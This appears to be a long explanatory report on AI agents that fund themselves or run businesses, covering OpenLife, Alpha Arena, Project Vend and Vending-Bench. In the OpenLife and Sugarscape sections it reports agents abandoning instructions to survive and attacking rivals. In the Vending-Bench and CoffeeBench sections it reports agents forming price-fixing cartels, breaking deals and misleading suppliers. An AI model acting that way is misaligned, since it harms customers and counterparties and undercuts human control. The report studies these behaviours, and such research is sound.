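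p(W) = exp(−θW)

for some constant θ. To find it, let X be the surplus on one day. The chance of ruin today must equal the average chance of ruin tomorrow, which requires E[exp(−θX)] = 1. If X follows a bell curve, that average is exp(−θμ + θ²σ²/2). It equals 1 when θ = 2μ/σ², and therefore

p(W) ≈ exp(−2μW/σ²)

The table uses a standard deviation of $20 a day throughout.

| Average surplus per day | Starting balance | Chance of ever running out |
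|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 61% |
| $2 | $100 | 37% |
| $6 | $100 | 5% |
| $1 | $600 | 5% |

The surplus and the balance enter the formula only as a product, so multiplying an agent's balance by six improves its chance of survival exactly as much as multiplying its surplus by six. If 100 agents start with $100 each and another 100 start with $600 each, and all of them run a surplus of $1 a day on average, about 39 of the first group and 95 of the second survive. So 71 percent of the survivors are agents that started with $600, although all 200 were equally able.

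Selection can even lower the population's average earnings. If the agents with $100 earned $2 a day and those with $600 earned $1, the average before any failures would be $1.50. About 63 of the better agents and 95 of the worse ones would survive, and the survivors would average $1.40. For this to happen, agents with smaller deposits must tend to have better prompts, for instance because hobbyists write better prompts than funds with money to spend. Nobody knows whether deposits and ability are related in this way.

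An Automaton that funds a child divides its balance. If one with $600 gives half to an equally able copy, each has a 22 percent chance of running out, and the chance that both do is 22 percent of 22 percent, or about 5 percent. The family line now has two members and is no more likely to die out than when the parent held the full $600. This assumes that their luck is independent, which is doubtful if they sell the same service to the same customers.

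The formula also assumes that the surplus doesn't drift and that nobody takes money out. If a deployer regularly removes everything above a fixed amount, the balance stays low enough for a run of losses to empty it, so even a profitable agent eventually fails. The bell curve also understates the danger from rare, large losses. For the freelance agent in the first section with $50 and 90 percent acceptance, which gains $8 on most days and occasionally loses $32, the formula gives a 6 percent chance of ruin, while the true figure is about 9 percent.

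### OpenLife: six agents with $600 each

Artificial life research tries to reproduce features of living things in computers and other artificial media. Most of this research has used small simulated worlds. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent can keep itself going in the real world. The researchers ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw and reported on about twelve weeks of their activity, ending in mid-June 2026.

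The agents had no assigned task. They could browse, write code, send messages and publish under their own names. The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while liv and ne used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called me used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Each agent kept a long-term memory and a set of files about its aims and character. It could rewrite these files, and the software included them in the model's input at every wake-up.

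Each of the six agents received $600. The software deducted the cost of its model calls, and the researchers considered an agent dead when its budget ran out. No agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid the agents $15 a day, which they called a basic income, and all six kept running.

Sami, the first agent, started on 27 March. Four days later it published its accounts on the programmers' site DEV in *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026), reporting running costs of $12 to $15 a day and no income. At that rate $600 lasts 40 to 50 days, and the basic income began on day 43. Without income, ruin is certain whatever the deposit, and another $600 would only have postponed it to late June.

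The same post mistakenly sets a target of $24 a day "just to break even". That number is the remaining $540 divided by the 23 days the agent believed it had left. To break even, the agent only had to cover its running costs of at most $15 a day, which was still far more than it ever earned.

### What the agents tried

The researchers had set sami's heartbeat to run the model every five minutes. Each time, the model found nothing to do and stopped, at a cost of a few cents. These runs used 85 percent of the budget in the first two days, according to sami openlife (2026), in *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Freedom and $600*. The researchers then lengthened the interval, and the system later let each agent set its own.

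By the fourth day, sami had written 14 articles for DEV, which had 35 views in total. It had made four bids on a job market for agents, where each job drew 16 to 29 competing bids. It had also submitted four pieces of code to a project that promised up to $375 for them, but the project's page had since disappeared. In another early post, sami wrote that, as a program, it had no bank account or identity document and could not register on freelance sites under its own name.

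samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* lists five channels that failed within the first 40 days. DEV banned the agent's account without giving a reason, a Japanese site for programmers suspended another, and a third site limited how often the agent could post. One job market rejected every bid, and a second never produced any work.

Masumori and colleagues report that the agents responded by writing less, putting more of their own experience into their writing, moving from general platforms to ones that suited them better, and spending more effort on a few relationships than on mass posting. One reader had dismissed the mass posts as "slop", which is what Buterin had predicted agents of this kind would produce.

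The agents also became more careful with strangers. Liv accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to keep a trust level for each contact in memory. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job site, it warned the others. Agents can share lessons stored in memory files immediately, without any agent going bankrupt or successful agents being copied.

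Some of the changes came from people. sami openlife writes in *I Got a Job at an AI Company. I Am the AI* that someone told the agent to stop summarising the news and write about itself, and that the resulting article got 59 views, while its news pieces had each got three at most. Someone also told it that it was too complacent about earning nothing, and it then began looking for paid coding tasks. The same day it accepted an offer to join Their Inc., which is also one of the first author's affiliations. The researchers say they created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for, but mostly did not direct their daily behaviour. A seventh agent, kei, changed the others' code under human supervision.

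The researchers give two reasons why the agents couldn't earn a living. The first is that the internet is built for human users, with phone checks at sign-up and tests designed to keep programs out. The second is that the models were competent at solving problems they were given but much weaker at finding problems that would pay to solve. Benchmarks of completed tasks don't measure this second skill, because they supply the task.

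### Fifty dollars, five dollars and the cost of earning them

On about day 79, sami compiled 20 of its essays into a short book and priced it at $5. Masumori and colleagues report that a stranger bought a copy on day 85, and call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. But in a post from day 79, sami had already reported earning $50 from a client who paid it in the second week to build a bot.

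The two accounts are compatible if the bot was an assigned task, or if someone on the project found the client. The researchers' wording allows this, but neither account identifies the client, so it remains a guess. There is also a small conflict over the date of the book sale. In *170 Essays, 1 Sale*, samiopenlife dates the sale to 14 June, which is day 80 if 27 March was day 1.

The agent's cost figures are less useful than they look because it seems to have multiplied its age in days by whatever daily limit applied at the time. samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* reports $870 after 58 days, which is 58 times $15. Another figure, $2,370 after 79 days, is 79 times $30. If both were right, the agent would have spent $1,500 in three weeks, or about $71 a day, more than twice the higher daily limit of $30.

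The researchers' numbers give a better estimate. The agent had used up $600 by 9 May and then received $15 a day for five weeks, which adds $525. If the limit rose to $30 soon after day 58, the added amount would be closer to $840. The agent therefore probably spent between $1,100 and $1,500 in total by day 79, assuming it used its full allowance. Its $50 covered 3 to 5 percent of that.

Even with the book, the agent still had only one sale by day 99, after writing 170 essays. A day later, samiopenlife gave its balance as $0.21 in *Not a Milestone, a Method*. Since running costs were at least $12 a day, an agent that really depended on that balance would have run out of money in less than half an hour.

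### Did five of the six die?

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a more dramatic account, in which the researchers gave the agents $600 each and abandoned them. Five ran out of money and shut down, while sami supported itself by finding freelance work and selling books. Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI training and tools, warns that all of this comes from a single thread on the social network X.

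The thread's account of the method is wrong, since the researchers helped throughout and could halt any agent. The thread is also wrong that sami paid its own way, because sami lived on the basic income like the others. The reported deaths of the other five are harder to rule out entirely. All six agents were still running in June, after each had spent its $600, so the five can't have died from running out of their original budgets. The researchers may have withdrawn the basic income from some agents over the summer, but there is no first-hand report that they did. If they did, the survivor kept running because people chose to keep paying for it.

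In *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*, samiopenlife explains that by June the budget was a daily limit. The agent's death was therefore temporary: it stopped when it reached the limit and started again at seven the next morning, Tokyo time.

### Taking out the clause against self-preservation

OpenClaw's standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own and includes the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed that instruction and the assistant role. They instead told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the speaker labels in the transcripts the agents read from Assistant and User to Self and Other.

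To see what changed, the researchers sorted about 10,500 chat messages by what had prompted them, counting a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Early on, the agents wrote almost nothing but replies. After the change, spontaneous messages rose steeply and later made up most of the total. When the $15 daily limit took effect, the agents wrote fewer messages, but the spontaneous share stayed high.

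The researchers think the new wording probably caused much of this shift, but they can't separate its effect from behaviour that emerged by itself. They also changed the memory system and added tools during the run. The agents sometimes found and discussed descriptions of the project, so some of what they wrote about survival may echo what the researchers had written about them. None of this made the agents better at earning. The extra activity was mostly writing, conversation and music, which cost money to produce and brought in $5.

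The agent's moving posts about its approaching end are weak evidence that a shortage of money creates a will to survive. Its designers had deleted an instruction against such a will and told the agent that it was alive. Its death was also the subject that readers responded to, so posts about it served as advertising. The post on day 79, for example, ends with a request to buy the agent's essays.

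### Scarcity in a simulation

Two members of the OpenLife team had earlier studied the effect of scarcity in a fully controlled setting. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in the style of Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid, but with language models controlling the agents. Each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. It could collect more energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy.

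When energy was plentiful, the agents shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents running on the strongest models attacked in more than 80 percent of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay across a zone of deadly poison. All of them complied when there was no poison, but only 33 percent did when there was, and many of the others abandoned the task to stay alive.

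Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of human text has given the models habits that favour survival. The refusals are the stronger evidence, because the agents abandoned a direct instruction to go. The attacks are harder to interpret. A grid where food is running out and "attack" is a listed action resembles many games and stories, so a model may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Killing also had few consequences for the attacker, as there were no police or courts and no other agent would refuse to deal with it later.

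The OpenLife agents faced a shortage too, but Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources, escalate harmfully or escape their limits. The researchers don't regard this as proof of safety, since people controlled the agents' money, watched what they did and could stop them. The agents also had less to gain from aggression, because from May they received the same $15 however they behaved, and no agent could increase its share by harming another.

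### Prompt or selection

None of the behaviour in OpenLife came from selection, because the researchers kept all six agents alive and copied none of them. The agents did grow more distinct. In early April, the researchers could barely tell them apart by the content of their unprompted texts, but by mid-May the researchers could do so much better. A copy could inherit the memories and self-written files behind such differences.

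The experiments and projects so far differ in whether an agent knows its balance and, separately, in whether that balance affects how long the agent lasts or how often it is copied.

| | Balance decides survival or copying | Balance does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows its balance | Automaton, as designed | OpenLife, with its basic income |
| Agent does not | Accuracy and token markets | Neutral control |

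An agent in the top row can react to a low balance in its first week by saving, begging or cheating, if its model is inclined to. Changing the prompt or hiding the balance might stop this the same day. Selection in the left column works even on agents that know nothing about money, such as those in the simulated market. Telling those agents not to seek survival would have no effect, because they weren't seeking it.

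Automaton combines the two, so it would be hard to say why its agents behaved as they did. If a family line of Automatons became more aggressive over several generations, the cause could be that agents with aggressive prompts earned more, that the agents had become poorer and reacted to it, or that parents under pressure wrote harsher prompts for their children. Researchers could find out by running the same agents in all four cells of the table, showing half of them their balance and copying half of them at random. An easier first step would be to use the family records that Automaton's software already keeps, if someone added each creator's deposits to them and kept those separate from the agent's earnings.

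## Trading profit as a measure of fitness: Alpha Arena

The OpenLife agents couldn't earn a living partly because they couldn't find anyone to pay them. A trading agent doesn't need customers, only an account at an exchange that accepts orders from software, and it can measure its gains and losses within minutes. This makes trading profit an attractive fitness signal for selecting agents. Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money, gives some idea of how well profit measures skill.

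### Six accounts of $10,000

The start-up Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena for 17 days, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each and traded on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid with no human intervention. Nof1 describes the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can go long, which pays if the price rises, or short, which pays if it falls. Traders can also use leverage to take a position larger than their deposit. At ten times leverage, a price move of 1 percent changes the deposit by 10 percent. The contest limited leverage to 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest.

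Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model recent prices and trading indicators for six coins, along with the state of its account. The models got no news. They could open a position, hold it or close it, and their one goal was to maximise profit.

Nof1 owned the money throughout. A model could use it only for trades and their fees, and Nof1 mentions no charge for model calls, so the contestants were not self-funded agents. Nof1 called each model roughly 10,000 times during the season. At five cents a call, that would have used up the second-placed model's profit.

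### Results of the first season

Two models made money and four lost a great deal, but press reports disagree about how much the four lost. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the same profits and losses as Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, and these match the percentages in Sina. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different figures, which it attributes to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

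| Model | Final balance from Protos' figures | Final balance in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

On Protos' figures, Nof1 lost $16,829 of its $60,000, or 28 percent.

Gemini made 238 trades, Qwen 43 and Claude 38. Qwen still paid the most in fees, at $1,654, or about $38 a trade, while Gemini paid $1,331, or less than $6 a trade. This fits Nof1's observation that Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of Gemini's. Fees made up less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, so most of the loss came from losing trades.

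Nof1 influenced how much risk the models took. In test runs before the season, the models traded so often that fees dominated the results. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage.

The balances swung widely as a result. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October. A week later, DeepSeek was up 5 percent and Qwen 22 percent. Claude was up 23 percent early on 20 October, when its account of $12,296 held positions worth $91,219, all betting on rising prices. The positions were 7.4 times the size of the account, so a 1 percent fall in its three coins would have cost Claude 7.4 percent of its balance. Claude finished the season down 31 percent.

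### How little 17 days can show

The Sharpe ratio is a trader's average return, above what a safe deposit pays, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Let μ be the true average excess return per year and σ its standard deviation. The average over a record of T years has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing μ by this error gives the t-statistic that a typical record would show:

t ≈ μ / (σ/√T) = (annual Sharpe ratio) × √T

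Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than chance. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach that, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. Over seventeen days, or 0.047 years, a ratio of 1 gives a t of about 0.2, and reaching 2 would require a ratio above 9. Recording the balance every minute doesn't help much, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last balances.

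Suppose five traders have no skill and a sixth has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and all six take equal and independent risks. The skilled trader would win a 17-day contest about 22 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent if skill made no difference. In a four-year contest, it would win about 76 percent of the time.

Nof1 warned before the season ended that early successes might be luck and that one short run could not identify the best model.

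### A second contest and two replayed markets

Nof1 held a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology stocks. Each model ran in four versions, and each version had $10,000, for a total of $320,000. One version had no special rules, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the model its rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage.

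Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the whole portfolio lost about a third of its capital. Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12 percent and made money in all four versions, according to a post by Azhang in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only two of their 28 accounts. Grok's four profits came from the same stocks in the same two weeks, so they are far from four independent tests.

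GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came second and third, so the top three places went to newer versions of the three models that had lost the most in the first season. The markets were different too, so this doesn't prove that the first ranking was pure chance, but a deployer who had used it to choose a trader would have chosen badly. By late November 2026 Nof1 had not started Season 2, according to Sina.

Other contests show the same pattern. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle counted 11 trading arenas, all with at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With enough contestants, at least one nearly always finishes ahead by chance, as in Borel's coin-tossing example.

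Researchers can get longer records by replaying past markets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on American stocks in the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. The agents started with a simulated $100,000, made decisions once a week, and saw each headline only after its publication time. Wang then split each return into two parts. The first comes from exposure to the whole market and to broad styles such as growth stocks, which an investor can get without picking stocks. The rest, called alpha, is what good stock-picking would add.

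None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A single run is a weak test, since its alpha would have to be around 14 percent a year to be significant, but the average alpha across all runs was −2.3 percent. Exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return in the median run. The agents' decisions did about as well when each stock was replaced with a random one from the same sector. Among the entries Wang began with, the 95 percent interval for a Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, as the formula above predicts for one year of data.

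Most of Wang's models were small or mid-sized. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each model wrote code to choose Chinese stocks, received feedback on 2022 and 2023, and then committed to one strategy for 2024. Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts. The result covers only one year in one market, though any memory the models had of 2024 should have helped them.

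### What copying the winner would copy

Nobody copied the winners within Alpha Arena. But a deployer could run many trading agents, shut down the worst every few weeks and reuse the prompt of the best.

Much of the winner's lead would be luck, which a copy can't inherit. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier trading benchmarks for largely ignoring this randomness.

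Leverage is different, because a line in the prompt can pass it on to an agent's copies. Suppose six traders have no skill, and one takes five times as much risk as the others. It would win about 41 percent of contests and come last in another 41 percent. A deployer who copies only the winner would copy the risky trader more than twice as often as if all six took equal risk. An agent also cannot lose more than it holds, which makes large risks more attractive still.

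Copies of the winner would inherit its market exposure along with its prompt. When Wang added one rule to a GPT-based agent's prompt, asking for 30 percent cash in uncertain markets, the share of its portfolio held in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that in live markets, the framework around a model affected results more than the choice of model.

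The return on an exposure depends on the period. In Wang's tests, agents that avoided growth stocks saved money in 2022, while those that favoured them did best in 2020. Selection after a year like 2020 would fill a population with agents that hold growth stocks, and they would all lose money when those stocks fell. An owner who looked at each agent's record separately could easily miss this shared risk.

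### The Kelly rule

Short contests favour large bets, but large bets can ruin traders who reinvest everything over a long time. The physicist John Kelly worked out the best size for a repeated bet in 1956, in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Suppose a trader has a 60 percent chance of winning a bet at even odds, so that a win adds the stake and a loss removes it. If the trader stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, the logarithm of its wealth grows on average by

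g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The calculation uses logarithms because wealth multiplies from bet to bet, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so the best stake, f, is 20 percent of wealth.

| | Stake 20% | Stake 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit per bet, as a share of wealth | 4% | 10% |
| Average change in log wealth per bet | +0.020 | −0.034 |
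| Typical result of $100 after 100 bets | $749 | $3.34 |
| Average result of $100 after 100 bets | about $5,050 | about $1.4 million |

The larger stake has the higher expected profit, but only because a few traders make enormous gains. The typical trader, who wins 60 bets and loses 40, ends up nearly bankrupt.

The ranking is reversed after only five bets. A trader who stakes 50 percent of its money each time and wins four of the five bets multiplies its money by 2.53, while one who stakes 20 percent and wins all five multiplies it by only 2.49. If ten traders use each stake and their luck is independent, a trader staking 50 percent leads after five bets at least 98 percent of the time. A deployer who copied the leader at that point would spread the strategy that loses nearly everything over a hundred bets.

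Kelly's rule requires the trader to know the odds. The trader who stakes 50 percent could be following the rule perfectly if it believes its chance of winning is 75 percent. Overconfidence then has the same effect as excessive leverage. Nof1 found that Qwen usually reported the highest confidence of the six models and GPT-5 the lowest, and that confidence seemed unrelated to performance.

### When markets select accurate beliefs

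Friedman thought that competition rewards those who behave as if they were well informed. Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined this idea for investors in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). In their model, one of several possible states occurs in each period, and each asset pays in only one state. Traders reinvest part of their wealth, dividing that part among the assets. If they all reinvest the same fraction, a trader who divides it in proportion to the states' true probabilities eventually holds almost all the wealth, provided the others keep dividing theirs differently.

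Suppose the first of two states has a probability of 60 percent. Trader A splits its money 60 to 40, and trader B splits it equally. The logarithm of the ratio of A's wealth to B's grows by an average of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 per period, the same as in the Kelly example. If they start with equal wealth, A needs about 230 periods, or more than four years of weekly bets, to hold 99 percent of their combined wealth.

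Accurate beliefs alone are not enough to win in this model. A trader who knows the true odds but splits its money equally out of caution loses to one who wrongly believes the chance is 58 percent and splits its money 58 to 42. A trader with a worse portfolio can also win by saving more. If B reinvests 98 percent of its wealth each period and A only 95 percent, B gains 0.031 per period from saving more, which outweighs A's portfolio advantage of 0.020.

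In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni modeled traders who choose how much to save. He assumed that they were equally patient and that markets were complete, meaning that people could trade a claim on every possible outcome. Under these conditions, traders with accurate predictions prosper and those who keep making worse predictions lose their share of wealth, regardless of how willing either group is to take risks. A trader who underestimates the chance of an outcome sells claims on it too cheaply and then has to pay out more often than expected.

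Blume and Easley extended this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They showed that if markets are complete and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, so a very patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. They also showed that incomplete markets can fail to select for accurate beliefs. For example, a trader whose mistaken beliefs lead them to save more can drive out a trader whose beliefs are correct.

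Real markets are incomplete, and deployers can add or remove money at any time. Agents that use the same model may also share most of their beliefs, in which case selection acts mainly on how much they stake and save. Even where the theorems hold, they concern how accurately traders predict outcomes that people can trade on, not whether traders are honest or harm outsiders.

### Growth without dividends

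A trader that reinvests all its profits can outgrow a better one that pays some of them to an owner. A person who lives on trading profits has to spend some of them, and shareholders usually want dividends, but an agent with its own wallet can reinvest everything unless its deployer takes a share. At a return of 8 percent a year, an agent that pays out nothing multiplies its wealth by 4.7 in 20 years, while one that pays out four percentage points a year multiplies it by only 2.2. An agent that earns 6 percent and keeps it all multiplies its wealth by 3.2 over the same period.

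Running costs have the same effect as a dividend, and they take a larger share of small accounts. The hypothetical freelance agent in the first section cost $32 a day to run, or $11,680 a year. At a return of 8 percent, a trading agent with those costs would need $146,000 to keep its balance level. With $10,000, it would need a return of 117 percent.

Returns also tend to fall as an account grows, because large orders move prices against the trader. In Wang's simulator, the extra cost per dollar traded equals the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. At 2 percent volatility, an order for one ten-thousandth of the day's volume costs an extra 0.02 percent, and an order a hundred times larger costs an extra 0.2 percent. An agent that replaced all its holdings every week would lose about 2 percent a year with orders of the smaller size and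 21 percent with the larger. Splitting the money among copies of the agent wouldn't avoid the cost if they all bought the same stocks on the same day.

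## Agents that run a shop for an owner: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

The contestants in Alpha Arena traded with Nof1's money, and Nof1 bore their losses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, have given agents shops to run on the same terms. Running a shop is closer to ordinary work than trading, since the agent has to find goods that people want, set prices and deal with customers who ask for favours. Because a company covered the losses, it could keep a losing agent running long enough to find out what was wrong.

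### Losses in the office shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on the company's chat system. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and its prompt included the rule that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

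Claudius lost money, mostly by charging too little. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Its largest loss came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too, so Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

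Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. In a market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, a copy of a more profitable agent would soon have replaced Claudius. This selection would have removed the foolish discounts, but it would have acted just as strongly against fair refunds, which also lower the balance.

### What the owner changed

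Anthropic repaired the agent instead of replacing it. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. A new prompt made it research prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

Anthropic considers these fixed procedures among its most effective changes. However, it also changed the model, tools and prompt during the same period, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

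Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had much the same weaknesses.

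People still prevented some expensive mistakes. A person had to check each purchase before Claudius could pay for it. The two agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic might have been held responsible for either deal, so its staff had a reason to intervene.

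Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their own newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The owners could carry on with their other machines.

Anthropic's office was one of several test sites. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office. The agent probably did improve, but Petersson has an interest in praising it because Andon Labs now offers a platform for running companies with agents.

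### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco gift shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. The founders cared more about learning where an agent fails than about making a profit.

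Early reports of the shop's finances conflict. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying in April that Luna was making a profit. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports a loss of about $13,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the same $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent. Some of that money may have bought stock that was still on the shelves.

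By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of its model calls, according to a reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot. The shop's losses were larger than that $40,000 fall. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 of the fall for everything else. If revenue didn't even cover the model calls, that $2,500 can't have paid for stock and two employees as well. Andon Labs must have been paying some bills outside Luna's budget, most likely the wages, since it is the legal employer.

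At $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would last until about the end of April 2027, when roughly two years of rent, or $180,000, would still be due. The landlord has a lease with Andon Labs, so this needn't be a worry. A landlord with a claim only on Luna's wallet would probably want much of the rent in advance.

The employees don't always do what Luna asks. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores requests to check the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder before dismissing the worker.

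### Vending-Bench and its price agreements

Before it ran real shops, Andon Labs built a simulated one called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs averages each model's score over five runs.

A summary of the rules, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives a starting balance of $500 and a fee of $2 a day. An agent goes bankrupt after missing the fee for ten days, and its score is its final bank balance. The summary also lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens and a typical output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If the charge applies to all of them, output costs an agent $16 to $27 a day. With the daily fee included, an agent that sold nothing would use up its $500 in 17 to 27 days. This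 makes Vending-Bench 2 one of the few benchmarks with something like a self-funded agent's running costs.

In the competitive version, several agents sell on the same street and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

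An invented example shows why an agent might make such an agreement and then break it. Three machines share 90 customers a day, and each can of soda costs the seller $1. At an agreed price of $2.50, each machine sells 30 cans and makes $45. If one drops its price to $2.40 and attracts 60 customers, it makes $84 while the others make $22.50 each. The agreement increases profits at the customers' expense, and breaking it is more profitable until the others respond. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, but a simulated agent pays no fine unless the designers include one.

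*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in which agents also misled suppliers in business simulations. Agents have a similar incentive to withhold refunds, because they keep the money and lose by it only if the customer stops buying or someone can force them to pay. These simulations do not copy the most profitable agents, so such conduct comes from the model and its instruction to maximise profit. But the conduct increases an agent's balance, so selection on the balance would preserve it.

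### Invented revenue in a coffee market

Sugiura and colleagues built CoffeeBench to study agents that do business with each other. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an agent, trade for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The researchers tested eight models, each running one roaster while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

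Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the roaster, with an average net income of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Three of the eight models earned less than a simple program with fixed rules. Part of Sonnet's lead came from hard bargaining, as it paid farmers about $4 a kilogram for beans while the other models paid $5 to $7. The researchers consider this gain largely a transfer from the farms and not an increase in what the market produces, but selection on income would favor both equally.

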